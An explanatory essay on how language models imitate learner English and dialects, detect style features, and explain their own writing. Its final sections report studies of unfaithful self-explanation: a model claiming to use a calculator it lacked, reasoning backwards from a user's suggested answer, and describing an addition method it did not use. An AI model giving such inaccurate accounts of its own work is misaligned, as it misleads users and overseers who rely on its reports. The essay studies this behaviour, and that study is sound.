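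In a long conversation, a model may follow a request at first and then drift away from it. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) measured this in four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model tutored a beginner, intermediate or advanced student in Spanish, with levels taken from the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a standard scale of language ability. The same model played the student, with a separate chat history. Each model had 30 conversations of nine turns at each level, 360 in all.

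At first, as requested, the tutors' messages to beginners were the easiest to read and those to advanced students the hardest, according to three readability formulas. But messages at all levels generally became longer and harder to read as the conversation went on, and the differences between levels shrank. Those differences were small from the start, since even the messages to advanced students were about as readable as texts for Spanish schoolchildren.

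These conversations show the fading but not its cause. One possible cause is that the instruction makes up a smaller share of the model's input with every turn. Another is that the simulated student's prompt set no level, so the tutor may have adapted to a "beginner" who wrote quite advanced Spanish. The tutors were also supposed to write simple, correct Spanish, and a learner's mistakes or a dialect may fade at a different rate. Repeating the request every few turns is an obvious remedy, but Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan didn't test it.

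### Are samples better than a label?

A user can paste in some writing and ask for more like it instead of naming a style. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this on 400 ordinary writers of emails, blogs, news articles and Reddit posts. They gave each model five texts by one person and a summary of a sixth, then asked it to write the sixth in that person's style. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

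Four programs judged the results:

- an attribution program, which picks the most likely author from a list;
- a verification program, which decides whether the imitation and the real text have the same author;
- a style profile of each author, built from counts of features in the author's real writing;
- GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

The programs worked fairly well on human-written texts. For example, the verification program was right about 88% to 91% of the time, and GPTZero classified at least 99% of the texts as human.

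The models came closer to the writers' styles in news and email than in blogs and forum posts. They often fell back on a generic tone, and the detector easily recognised their texts as AI-written. Giving them more samples helped only a little.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the more structured formats of news and email. News articles also leave less room for personal style, so a model's ordinary tidy prose is already close to how such articles are written. The style profiles support this explanation for news but not for email. They matched real news articles to the right author 69% of the time, compared with 79% for emails and 82% for blogs.

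The attribution test may also overstate how well the models do on news. There were only 50 news writers, so five picked at random would include the right one 10% of the time, compared with 3% for the 150 email writers. Reporters also often cover a single subject, which the summary reveals.

These results aren't a reliable guide to what models can do in late 2026. Newer models have replaced most or all of the six tested, and the researchers ran those six at temperature 0, which suppresses a writer's less frequent habits. The baseline prompt contained only the summary, so the experiment compares writing samples with no guidance and doesn't show whether they work better than a label such as "informal blogger".

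The models that Sandoval and colleagues used needed real examples of AAE, as well as the dialect's name, to write convincing passages. But in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, detailed grammar rules worked better than a few samples. The rules also banned phonetic spelling, which may explain part of the advantage.

A sensible prompt would therefore combine several real samples with rules for when and how often each feature appears. The samples should vary because models can copy phrases from them, as they did with "how to say" in the dialogues from Gao and colleagues.

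Users can also edit a tidy draft themselves, but this works less well than they tend to think. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, that a model had drafted from their notes. They also wrote similar texts without help. On an automated measure of style similarity, editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation toward each person's own writing, but the edited texts remained much closer to the model's style than to the person's. Participants still considered them as representative of their own style as the texts they had written alone. A teacher who adds mistakes to a chatbot's essay could easily overlook how much of the model's style remains in the sentence structure and vocabulary.

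### Training a model on a dialect

Further training can make a dialect stronger, but the result depends on what the training rewards. After the extra pretraining described above, the *DiaLLM* researchers trained each model on sample answers that Multi-VALUE had converted into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. They then compared three ways of pushing the model further toward the dialect:

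- Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the dialect version more likely than the standard one.
- Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) has the model write four answers to each prompt, scores them with a formula and makes the better ones more likely, adjusting each word piece separately.
- Group Sequence Policy Optimisation (GSPO) uses the same scores but adjusts the probability of each answer as a whole.

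The formula for GRPO and GSPO combines a dialect score with two measures of whether the answer keeps the meaning of a reference answer:

R = 0.8 × dialect score + 0.1 × meaning score 1 + 0.1 × meaning score 2

dialect score = log(1 + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Each p is the probability, according to a separate program, that the answer contains a particular feature of the dialect. The formula counts 20 features for Australian English, 30 for Northern British and 38 for Indian. (The researchers put the three scores on a common scale before adding them.)

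Training for one dialect worked better than broad training on several. People and language models both judged its output more dialectal, and the output was reliably recognisable as dialect. But GRPO, which optimised most strongly for the dialect score, did not produce the writing that judges found most dialectal. The human comparisons covered only Llama, with two judges for each dialect, but a separate linguistic analysis supports them. It found that GRPO's texts had the fewest recognisable dialect markers in all three model families.

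The formula suggests one way this could happen. Suppose one Australian answer contains three unmistakable features and no trace of the other 17. Its dialect score is log(1 + 3), or about 1.39. A second answer has no clear feature, but the program gives each of the 20 a probability of 0.2, so its score is log(1 + 4), or about 1.61. The second answer scores higher, although an Australian would probably not recognize the dialect in it.

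Comprehension tests would not have revealed the problem. On Australian texts, the four versions of Llama (before this last step and after each of the three methods) scored between 87.2% and 87.4% at recognising whether the writer's opinion was positive or negative, although their writing visibly differed. The sample answers are also a weakness because Multi-VALUE sometimes produces sentences that no speaker would write, and a model that learns the answers perfectly will learn those sentences too.

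### Training on marked mistakes

For learner English, researchers can train a model on texts in which teachers or programs have already marked the errors. Luhtaru and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 to turn single corrected sentences back into the learners' originals, using about 9,000 to 31,000 sentences in each language. Programs trained on these artificial errors became better at correcting real ones, and improved more than programs trained on random errors. This suggests that the artificial errors resembled real mistakes.

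*Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* extends the idea to whole essays by training Qwen2-7B, a small chat model, on three collections of essays by English learners. Given the essay question and a level or score, the model learned to write the essay with a tag around each error giving its type and correction. A simple program then removed the tags and left the mistakes. For comparison, another version learned from the same essays without tags.

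To see which essays were more useful, the author trained an automatic essay scorer on each set and tested it on real essays, using three collections and four measures of accuracy. With the larger training sets, the tagged method did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but with only 50 or 100 training essays it had no consistent advantage. A useful training essay isn't necessarily a convincing imitation, so the direct comparison with real learners' errors is more relevant here.

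The model's mix of error types was fairly close to that of real learners. The Jensen–Shannon divergence at each level was mostly below 0.25, and for exam scripts from the Cambridge First Certificate it was mostly below 0.10. (These figures aren't comparable with the much smaller ones for Dango, which cover only seven features.) But even after training on thousands of real learner essays, the model generally made fewer errors per 100 words than real learners did. The gap tended to be widest at the lower levels, and in one collection it almost disappeared at the highest.

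The model also produced some repetition, contradictions and errors with the wrong tag in a sample of 30 essays from each collection. Its input didn't include the writer's first language, so it learned to write like a learner at a given level, but not like a speaker of a particular first language, such as Russian. Adding the first language to the input would be a small change to the method, provided that the collection records it and has enough essays from each group.

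## Can a model say correctly which features a text contains?

Models can identify many features of a text, but their lists need checking. When asked about one named feature of African American English (AAE) at a time, models find nearly every example, but the weaker ones also report the feature in many passages that lack it. A model can miss most of the errors in a learner's essay when asked to find them all. The reasons models give for learners' errors usually sound expert, but some don't fit the error or the language.

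### Rereading and repeating

Suppose a chatbot has just written a paragraph of Russian-style English, and a teacher asks which features it used. The paragraph and the request for it are still in the model's input, so the model can answer as any reader would, by looking through the paragraph for missing articles. If it correctly reports three missing articles, it has shown some skill at reading learner English. Another model could read the same paragraph and give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model knows how it wrote the paragraph.

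The model can also take its answer from the request. If a teacher types "leave out some articles and keep the vocabulary simple", the model may reply "I left out some articles and kept the vocabulary simple". That is true if the model followed the instructions, but it could write the same reply without checking the paragraph it wrote. Even the words "African American English" are enough to suggest the textbook list of features, so a model that wrote almost standard prose may still claim to have used habitual "be" and multiple negation. Taking the answer from the request does the most harm in this case, because it hides how weak the imitation is.

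Whether a claim about a text is true does not depend on which source the claim came from, so studies of how well models read other people's writing are good evidence here.

### One feature at a time

Suppose a chatbot says that it used five features of AAE. Three of them are in the passage and two aren't, and the passage contains three more that the chatbot didn't mention. Precision is the share of its claims that are right, 3/5. Recall is the share of the features present that it named, 3/6. The F1 score combines them and is low if either one is low:

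F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is about 0.55. The two wrong claims are false positives, which in a self-explanation are features the model says it used but didn't. A chatbot that lists every textbook feature will have perfect recall and many false positives.

De Timmerman and colleagues measured all three scores on their 100 excerpts of recorded AAE conversation. They had chosen interviews in which an African American interviewer knew the speaker well, because people often shift toward Standard English with strangers. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, both small, inexpensive models from 2025. They ran Gemini with and without reasoning, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

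Each question included a definition and an example of one feature. The model had to say whether the feature occurred anywhere in the stretch and quote the words that showed it. The researchers asked each question five times and took the majority answer. They also tried a second prompt, which each model wrote for itself after they told it that it was reporting too many false positives. The table gives averages over the five features and includes, for comparison, an older program that other researchers had trained on AAE interviews.

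| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with reasoning | Researchers' | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Gemini with reasoning | Its own | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemini without reasoning | Researchers' | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Gemini without reasoning | Its own | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Researchers' | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Its own | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
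| Older program | None | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

With the researchers' prompt, all three versions found almost every instance of the features, and they differed mainly in how many false positives they reported. The most difficult feature was the missing "-s" on verbs, as in "when he come down here", which occurred in 14 of the 100 stretches. GPT-4.1 mini found all 14 but also reported the feature in 47 stretches that didn't have it, so its precision was 14/61, or 23%. Gemini with reasoning also found all 14, with nine false positives. With its own prompt, it had only three false positives.

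The warning about false positives made GPT-4.1 mini too cautious about some features. It had found 23 of the 30 stretches with a missing "to be", but it found only 12 with its own prompt. The second set of scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers had learned about the false positives from the same 100 stretches.

The models rarely invented their evidence. Only about 4% of the quotations they gave for false positives failed to match the transcript, and most of those were loose versions of something a speaker had said. Usually, the models quoted a real phrase but gave it the wrong label. For example, they labelled "we was" as a missing "to be", although the verb is there and the feature is "was" with a plural subject. They mislabelled "it was four of us" in the same way.

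A false positive of this kind is hard for a user to catch. A chatbot might explain that it "dropped the verb 'to be' in 'we was late'". The quotation is accurate and the phrase isn't Standard English, so a reader who doesn't know the dialect will probably accept the explanation.

Even when a model was right that a feature was present, it sometimes quoted the wrong passage. For multiple negation, at least 98% of the quotations came from a turn where the linguist had marked the feature. For the missing "to be", which is harder to point to because there is no word to quote, the share ranged from 59% to 92%, depending on the model and prompt.

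These scores probably overstate how well the same models would answer "Which features did you use?" In early trials, De Timmerman and colleagues asked about all five features at once, and the models mixed up the features and quotations. The researchers then asked about each feature separately to avoid this, which an ordinary user wouldn't think to do.

Precision also depends on how common a feature is. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly reported the missing "-s" in 47 of the 86 stretches that did not contain this feature, or 55%. If 60 of the 100 stretches had contained it, the same error rate would have given 22 false positives, and precision would have been about 73% instead of 23%. A chatbot that has just written heavy AAE can therefore appear to judge its own text well by answering yes for every feature. A fair test has to include passages that lack some of the features.

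A single linguist made all the labels, and no AAE speaker took part. Each feature appeared in only 11 to 30 stretches, so the scores for individual features are rough.

### The best detector wrote the least AAE

De Timmerman and colleagues then had the models continue the same conversations. Each model received the five turns, the label of the next speaker and a one-line summary of what that speaker said next. The instructions were to write the most natural next turn and did not mention dialect. Each model wrote 50 versions for each stretch of conversation, 5,000 in all, and the older program checked them for the five features.

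At least one feature appeared in 14% of the speakers' real turns, compared with 7.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's turns, 7.1% of those from Gemini without reasoning and 5.0% of those from Gemini with reasoning. People left out "to be" in 6% of turns, compared with 2% to 3.2% for the models. Habitual "be" was almost absent from the models' turns, but this isn't a fault, because it was just as rare in the human ones.

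Reasoning made Gemini much better at finding AAE and, if anything, less likely to use it. De Timmerman and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning relies on mathematics, logic and code, which tend to be written in standardised language. I wouldn't put much weight on the gap between 5.0% and 7.1%, because the features were concentrated in a few conversations. Gemini with reasoning produced none in 63 of the 100 stretches, while in a handful of stretches the models used a feature in nearly all of their 50 attempts. The human figure also comes from only 100 turns, and the counting program misses some features.

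The summaries may also have pulled the models toward Standard English, since every model was given one to use while writing, and the one that the researchers print is in Standard English.

The linguist also compared 200 pairs of turns, without knowing which model wrote each one, and chose the more plausible continuation. GPT-4.1 mini won about three-quarters of its comparisons with either version of Gemini. But its turns were longer, and the longer turn won 72% of the comparisons that had a winner, so the linguist may have been responding to length.

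Nobody had asked these models to write in AAE, so the result shows that a model can recognise a dialect without adopting it in reply, not that it would fail to write it on request. A model that detects AAE well could still be useful when such a request fails, because it could report that its own text contains hardly any. Claude 2 had the opposite mismatch with the Russian-style errors in *RILEC*.

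### Finding errors in learners' English

GPT-4o found 38 of 39 grammatical errors in one study of learner English and about one in ten in another. Most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers asked it to do.

Šekrst and Kovačić (2026) report the high score in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*. They wrote 20 sentences based on common mistakes by biotechnology students and gave them, one at a time, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fifteen of the sentences contained grammatical errors. GPT-5 corrected all 39 errors and the other five models each corrected 38, and the misses were defensible alternatives. Every sentence needed some correction, so the test gives little evidence of how often models find errors in correct English.

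The low score comes from Acharya, Liebl and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing L1 Interference in English Learner Writing*. They had GPT-4o mark errors in whole assignments by Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese speakers on postgraduate courses at an American university. A linguist then checked 13% of the essays. When GPT-4o flagged an error, it was right 92% of the time, but it found only 113 of about 1,000 errors. Its label for the type of error matched the linguist's for only 61% of what it flagged.

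Essay length is one likely reason for the misses. Acharya and colleagues think that GPT-4o reported fewer of the errors in longer essays, which had more problems with sentence structure and word choice. Their prompt may be another reason. They told GPT-4o to prioritize errors that came from the writer's first language and asked it for each "erroneous word", which doesn't strictly cover a missing article.

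The AAE study found the opposite pattern, with high recall and many false positives. It asked whether a named feature was present, whereas GPT-4o had to find the errors itself in the other study. This difference plausibly explains the contrast, though the studies differ in other ways too. A user who asks "Did you leave out any articles?" may get a false yes, while one who asks "What did you change?" is more likely to get a short list that is correct but incomplete.

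*Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026), from the tutoring company Preply, has the test closest to an ordinary question about a text's features. It used transcripts of what learners said in lessons. The model received a learner's words and a corrected version, and had to list which of 34 grammar concepts the learner had attempted, quote the exact words and mark whether each use was correct. The list included correct uses as well as errors, which matters because correct forms are also part of a learner's style.

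GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, named the concepts in 689 ordinary utterances with 88% precision and 90% recall. When the quotation and the judgment of correctness also had to match, precision fell to 74% and recall to 76%. The older GPT-5.4 scored 68% and 63%.

A very small model that the company had trained for the task beat both, with 83% and 85%. This may be partly because it learned in training exactly where each quotation should begin and end. But on the strictest measure, it correctly identified only 56% of the learners' wrong uses. Outsiders can't check any of these figures because the transcripts are private.

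### What the question gives away

The other five sentences from Šekrst and Kovačić were grammatical but used everyday phrases where a scientist would use a technical term, such as "fat-liking colored substance" for a lipophilic pigment. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro caught 15 of the 19 phrases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught five, and GPT-4o caught two.

In a separate comparison with 18 phrases, GPT-4o's score rose from four to 17 when the researchers changed the prompt. Šekrst and Kovačić attribute the gain to naming the subject, the topic and the expected style. But the new prompt also told the model to look for "informal or lay language instead of the correct domain-specific terminology". Some of the gain may come from that instruction, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the other changes.

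A model may therefore recognise a feature that it fails to mention. When a model explains its own writing, the user's original request can act as the same kind of hint. For example, a novelist who asked for "simple, informal words" has already told the model which features to look for.

### Explaining the rule

A model can correct an error but explain it wrongly. *ArabiGEE* (2026) argues that free-form explanations make it hard to tell reliably whether a system has identified and explained an error correctly. Two good teachers may explain the same mistake in completely different words, so comparing a model's wording with a reference explanation doesn't work well.

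Šekrst and Kovačić discuss the models' explanations but do not score them separately. Their best example is the sentence "Neither the results nor the methodology suggests that the hypothesis are correct", where people disagree about whether to use "suggest" or "suggests". GPT-4o chose each form in six of 12 runs and never mentioned the disagreement. GPT-5 explained the rule it followed. Claude Opus 4.6 considered both forms and explained the competing rules. When the researchers pasted the sentences into ChatGPT without any instructions, it returned corrections and no explanations.

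In *RE²* (2025), GPT-4o's explanations of errors in Chinese were accurate 71% of the time, and including a rough explanation in the prompt improved them. After a human check, Preply counted about 95% of GPT-5.4's explanations as acceptable, but the model had been given the corrected sentence, which contains most of the information needed to explain the error.

Before the human check, Celikik and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge the explanations. It accepted 99% of those by GPT-5.4, a closely related model, and 94% to 95% of those by the company's own models. The difference disappeared when people checked the explanations. A user who asks one chatbot to verify another's explanation could be falsely reassured in the same way if both come from the same developer.

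### A right diagnosis with a wrong reason

The explanations so far concern the English rule a learner broke. It's harder to explain why a speaker of a particular language would break it, and *RILEC* notes that even trained professionals sometimes struggle to detect errors caused by the learner's first language.

In the study by Acharya and colleagues, GPT-4o was given each writer's first language and had to explain errors by naming a specific feature of that language. Two linguists, native speakers of Arabic and Mandarin, each checked ten of its cases and accepted all of them. Ten cases are too few to be conclusive, because a model whose reasons are right only three-quarters of the time would still get ten out of ten about once in 18 tries. In a larger check, a linguist agreed with 84% of the reasons. Recall was 4%, so GPT-4o missed nearly all the errors that the linguist traced to the first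 language.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly identified a misspelling by an Arabic speaker, who wrote "attande" for "attend". It then explained that Arabic speakers "might add extra vowels or alter consonant sounds" because Arabic lacks certain English sounds. But Arabic has all the consonants in "attend", and the learner spelled them correctly. Arabic vowels might explain the "a" in the middle, but not the silent "e" at the end. In their caption for this example, Acharya and colleagues give another reason, that Arabic writing usually leaves vowels unmarked.

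The prompt itself contains a clearer case. It gives "He to the store goes" as an example of German influence and "Beautiful is she" as an example of Japanese influence. Both have the wrong word order for ordinary English, but the explanations would make more sense with the languages swapped. German puts the verb second in a main clause, as English does in "He goes to the store", and "Beautiful is she" follows a possible German order. Japanese puts the verb last, as in "He to the store goes". A model that learned from these examples could identify the word-order error correctly and still attribute it to the wrong language.

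Some errors can be explained without a linguistic cause. Acharya and colleagues measured how far apart the wrong and right letters were on a keyboard, because typing slips usually hit a nearby key. On this measure, the misspellings that GPT-4o traced to the writer's first language weren't clearly different from the ones it called typing errors. This doesn't prove that the first group were typing errors, as the researchers point out, but it makes GPT-4o's explanation for them less certain.

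The linguists' checks also didn't compare learners from different backgrounds, so they can't show that Arabic speakers are especially likely to write "attande".

### When a label outweighs the grammar

A model that already knows the first language can always look for something in that language to fit the error. When GPT-4o had to name the language itself, without training on these texts, it was right 66% of the time. That is about what a program would score by always answering "Arabic", because two-thirds of the texts were by Arabic speakers. (Many of the texts were also very short, which makes the task harder.)

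A false clue can outweigh the grammar when a model identifies a writer's native language. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) added a misleading signature to each of 440 essays by speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish. An essay by an Italian, for example, could end with a Spanish name and the address of a language school in Madrid. They instructed the models to ignore such clues, judge by the language alone and give a reason.

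Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 96.5 out of 100 on the original essays and 24.6 on the essays with a misleading signature. The score is an average of F1 over the four languages. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 93.9 to 23.0. A remark about drinking espresso at the bar, or a similar national stereotype, did almost as much damage. The grammar of the essays was the same throughout, so a model that changed its answer also had to find new reasons in the same sentences. (Whether such reasons caused the answer is a separate question.)

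Removing names and places before the test protected the large Llama from false signatures but not from stereotypes. The researchers protected it from both by using separate prompts to examine grammar, vocabulary and other traits, without telling the model why, and a final prompt to combine the reports. With this method, the score stayed at about 73 with or without a false clue. That is much lower than the 96.5 on the original essays, so either the separate reports lost useful information or the model had been relying partly on the essays' subject matter under the ordinary prompt.

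The teacher names Russian in the request and asks the model to act on it, which is a stronger clue than any signature. Even if the paragraph turns out to be generic learner English, the model can still attribute every error in it to Russian.

### Describing a style in words

Many features of style aren't errors or dialect features, and a description such as "warm but formal" has no agreed answer to compare it with. In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) dealt with this by starting from the description. They compiled 1,010 style instructions, such as "Use short, punchy words", and had three models answer questions from internet forums while following between one and ten of these instructions. A good description of an answer's style should then match the instructions the model was given.

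The researchers asked another model, Ministral-8B, to describe the answers, and scored its descriptions in three ways:

- word overlap, the extent to which the description and the instructions use the same words;
- embedding similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares their meaning;
- the rating of a further model, which scored the match from 0 to 10.

The overlap measure can miss similar meanings. It would score "The vocabulary is simple and brisk" at zero against "Use short, punchy words" because the two share no words. The other two measures depend on how well a model understands style.

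Ministral's descriptions scored lower on all three than randomly drawn instructions. Part of this gap comes from the format, because random instructions have the same format as the right answer, whereas a free description may be longer or make different kinds of observation. Kim and Jurgens tried a prompt that specified the length and sentence structure, which helped, but the descriptions still scored lower than random instructions.

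The comparison also penalises accurate descriptions. A description loses marks if it mentions short paragraphs that the text does contain but nobody asked for, or if it correctly leaves out an instruction the model ignored. The method measures how well a model can reconstruct the request, which isn't quite the same as describing the text. A chatbot explaining its own writing could see the request and get a perfect score by copying it, without reading the text.

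Kim and Jurgens got better descriptions by training a small program to translate a numerical summary of a text's style into instructions. They also had a model follow the resulting description while answering a different question, since the new answer should resemble the old one if the description captures the style. These answers came closer to the original style than those of models that had seen a sample of the writing, even when a person had written the sample. But a description can be useful to a model and still give a human reader little information. One printed example includes "uses unreliable memory style" and "uses a flowchart-like logic", and it isn't obvious how anyone would check either.

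Ministral described answers it hadn't written. The detection and error studies also used texts by people, so their scores measure how well models read, not how well they describe their own writing. De Timmerman and colleagues could test this directly with the 15,000 turns their models wrote. They could ask each model the same questions as before about which of the five features its own turns contain, then compare the answers with a linguist's labels.

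## Does a model's account of why it wrote that way give the real cause?

A model's explanation of its own wording can be wrong about the cause and still sound convincing. Researchers found that one model claimed to use a calculator it didn't have, and worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested. The main experiments involve sums, quiz questions and failed computer tasks, not imitations of learners or dialect speakers. They show how "I left out 'the' because Russian has no articles" could be sound linguistics but a false account of why the model left the word out. They don't measure how often this happens.

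### People do this too

Psychologists have found the same problem in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon". That pair made students more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word doubled from 10% to 20%.

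The researchers then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them still remembered nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mother used it, or they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the words had probably had an effect. But their answers had little to do with the real effects. For some target words, nobody reported an influence. For another, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number the word pairs had probably affected.

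The experiment shows that the students as a group left out a cause, but not which students did. About 10% would have given the expected word without any cue, so roughly half of those who gave it after a cue would have said it anyway. For them, an explanation such as "My mother uses Tide" may have been complete.

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people judge which causes of their choices would be plausible, much as they would for someone else, rather than observing the real causes. Another of their experiments supports this. They gave 152 students an extract from a novel, and some versions left out a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers' reports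 seem to contain nothing that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

On this view, people are often right about their reasons because the real cause is often obvious. They are wrong when the real cause is easy to overlook or seems unlikely.

The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it was very widely cited but no experimental research programme had continued the work.

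Philosophers also dispute the best-known example, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. They never mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical reading rests on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to reveal. For instance, a shopper could be right that one pair seemed finer without knowing that its position made it seem so.

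### How far the comparison goes

A model that has to explain why it left out an article is in a similar position to the students. The request contains an obvious and plausible cause, the word "Russian". If Nisbett and Wilson's account also fits models, the explanation will often be correct when the request was the cause, but will tend to be wrong when the cause was less conspicuous, such as a sentence with a missing article earlier in the conversation.

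Researchers can measure a cue's effect more directly in a model than in a person. A student who has memorised "ocean–moon" can't then answer the question without having seen it, so Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups of different people. With a model, a researcher can start from the same point hundreds of times, with and without the cue, and measure how much the cue changes the odds of a given answer to that one prompt.

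People's past experiences can also be real causes of what they say. A student may name Tide as a detergent because they saw it at home for years. A chatbot that says "I've often heard Russians talk like this" has no such memories, so the statement is false. The model probably learned to say such things from text in which people explain themselves, and some of those people will have been wrong about their own reasons.

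### Changing the suspected cause

In the basic test of faithfulness, researchers change one suspected cause and keep everything else the same. They then check whether the output changes and whether the model's explanation mentions that cause.

Imagine that the teacher had earlier pasted in a message from a friend, which contained "I went to shop". Researchers could run the teacher's request 200 times after that message and 200 times after a corrected version ("I went to the shop"). The effect of the friend's mistake is the difference between two rates:

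effect = P(article missing | original message) − P(article missing | corrected message)

If the model leaves out 40% of the required articles after the original message and 15% after the corrected one, the effect of the friend's mistake is 25 percentage points. An explanation that mentions only Russian therefore leaves out an important cause. Russian may also be a cause, since it could account for some or all of the remaining 15%. As with the students, the test doesn't show what caused each omission. If the friend's mistake only adds omissions, the model would have included 25 of every 40 missing articles without it, but the text doesn't show which 25.

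A model could pass this test by mentioning everything in the prompt, so researchers also need a cue that has no effect. Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier that included one. People had to join two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Even after persistent questions, slightly fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one hadn't.

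*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear demonstration that a language model's explanation can omit the real cause of its answer. According to Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, it showed that features inserted into a prompt can bias a model's step-by-step reasoning, so the written steps don't always cause the answer. For example, a prompt might include several solved multiple-choice questions where the right answer is always A. If that pattern leads a model to choose A for the next question, but the model defends A with facts about the subject, its explanation omits the pattern.

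### Reasoning before the text, explanation after it

Turpin and colleagues studied reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and that reasoning can influence the answer. When a user asks "Why did you write it that way?", the model explains text it has already written, so the explanation can't have influenced that text. People often treat the two as the same kind of evidence despite this difference.

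Since a model's earlier words are part of the input for its later ones, a plan written beforehand, such as "Russian has no articles, so I'll leave out three", can make the omissions more likely. An explanation requested after the text is finished can't have influenced it and can at best describe the causes correctly.

Reasoning written before the text is therefore more likely to be a real cause, but it may not be one. The model might have left out the same three articles without the plan. Researchers can check by changing the plan to "I'll leave out no articles" and letting the model continue. If the model still leaves them out, the plan didn't cause the omissions.

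The problem persists in newer models that reason at length before answering. Szeider cites a 2025 study by Arcuschin and colleagues that found unfaithful reasoning in realistic settings, where nobody had planted a misleading cue. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, cite recent work on both sides. A 2025 paper is titled *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, while a 2026 paper by Mayne and colleagues makes "a positive case for faithfulness", arguing that self-explanations help people predict what a model will do. That is useful, but an explanation can help with prediction without giving the real cause. An explanation about Russian speakers' use of articles could help someone predict the model's next sentence just because it describes Russian learners accurately.

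Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) includes a direct comparison of faithful and unfaithful reasoning. The researchers looked for groups of internal signals that stand for recognisable ideas in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model, and traced how these groups affected each other and the output.

When the model had to work out the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step in its internal computation. When it had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute without a tool, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation.

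In another version of the cosine problem, the model had to multiply the cosine by five, and the user said they had got 4 as the final answer. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by five. Its written steps go from the cosine to the final answer, but its internal signals ran backward from the user's 4 to 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's steps changed to reach the new one. A suggested answer had no such effect on the square root problem. Changing the suggested answer and tracing the internal signals therefore led to the same conclusion about which reasoning was faithful.

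In an ordinary chat, many users ask for the text and the explanation in one message, such as "Write this as a Russian speaker would, then explain your choices." The model writes the explanation second, but it receives the request for one before it writes the text, and that can affect the text. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking a model to explain its decisions may change them. For example, the model might leave out articles, which is easy to explain, instead of subtly overusing some correct phrase. A user who wants to know how a model normally imitates a Russian speaker should probably ask for the explanation in a later message.

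### How Claude added 36 and 59

The clearest example of a model wrongly explaining how it reached an answer involves simple addition. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, which left no room to write out steps. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

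The researchers found two calculations running in parallel inside the model. One estimated the total at somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two to get 95, without carrying a 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to calculate sums separately from learning to explain them. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations that people had written, which describe the school method. But it had to learn to get the right answer "in its head" without such a guide, and it developed its own method. Its explanation therefore doesn't have to match its calculation.

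This looks like confabulation rather than lying, since there is no sign that the model had the true account and hid it. The school method does give 95, so a child could learn from the explanation. It is wrong only about how this model got 95.

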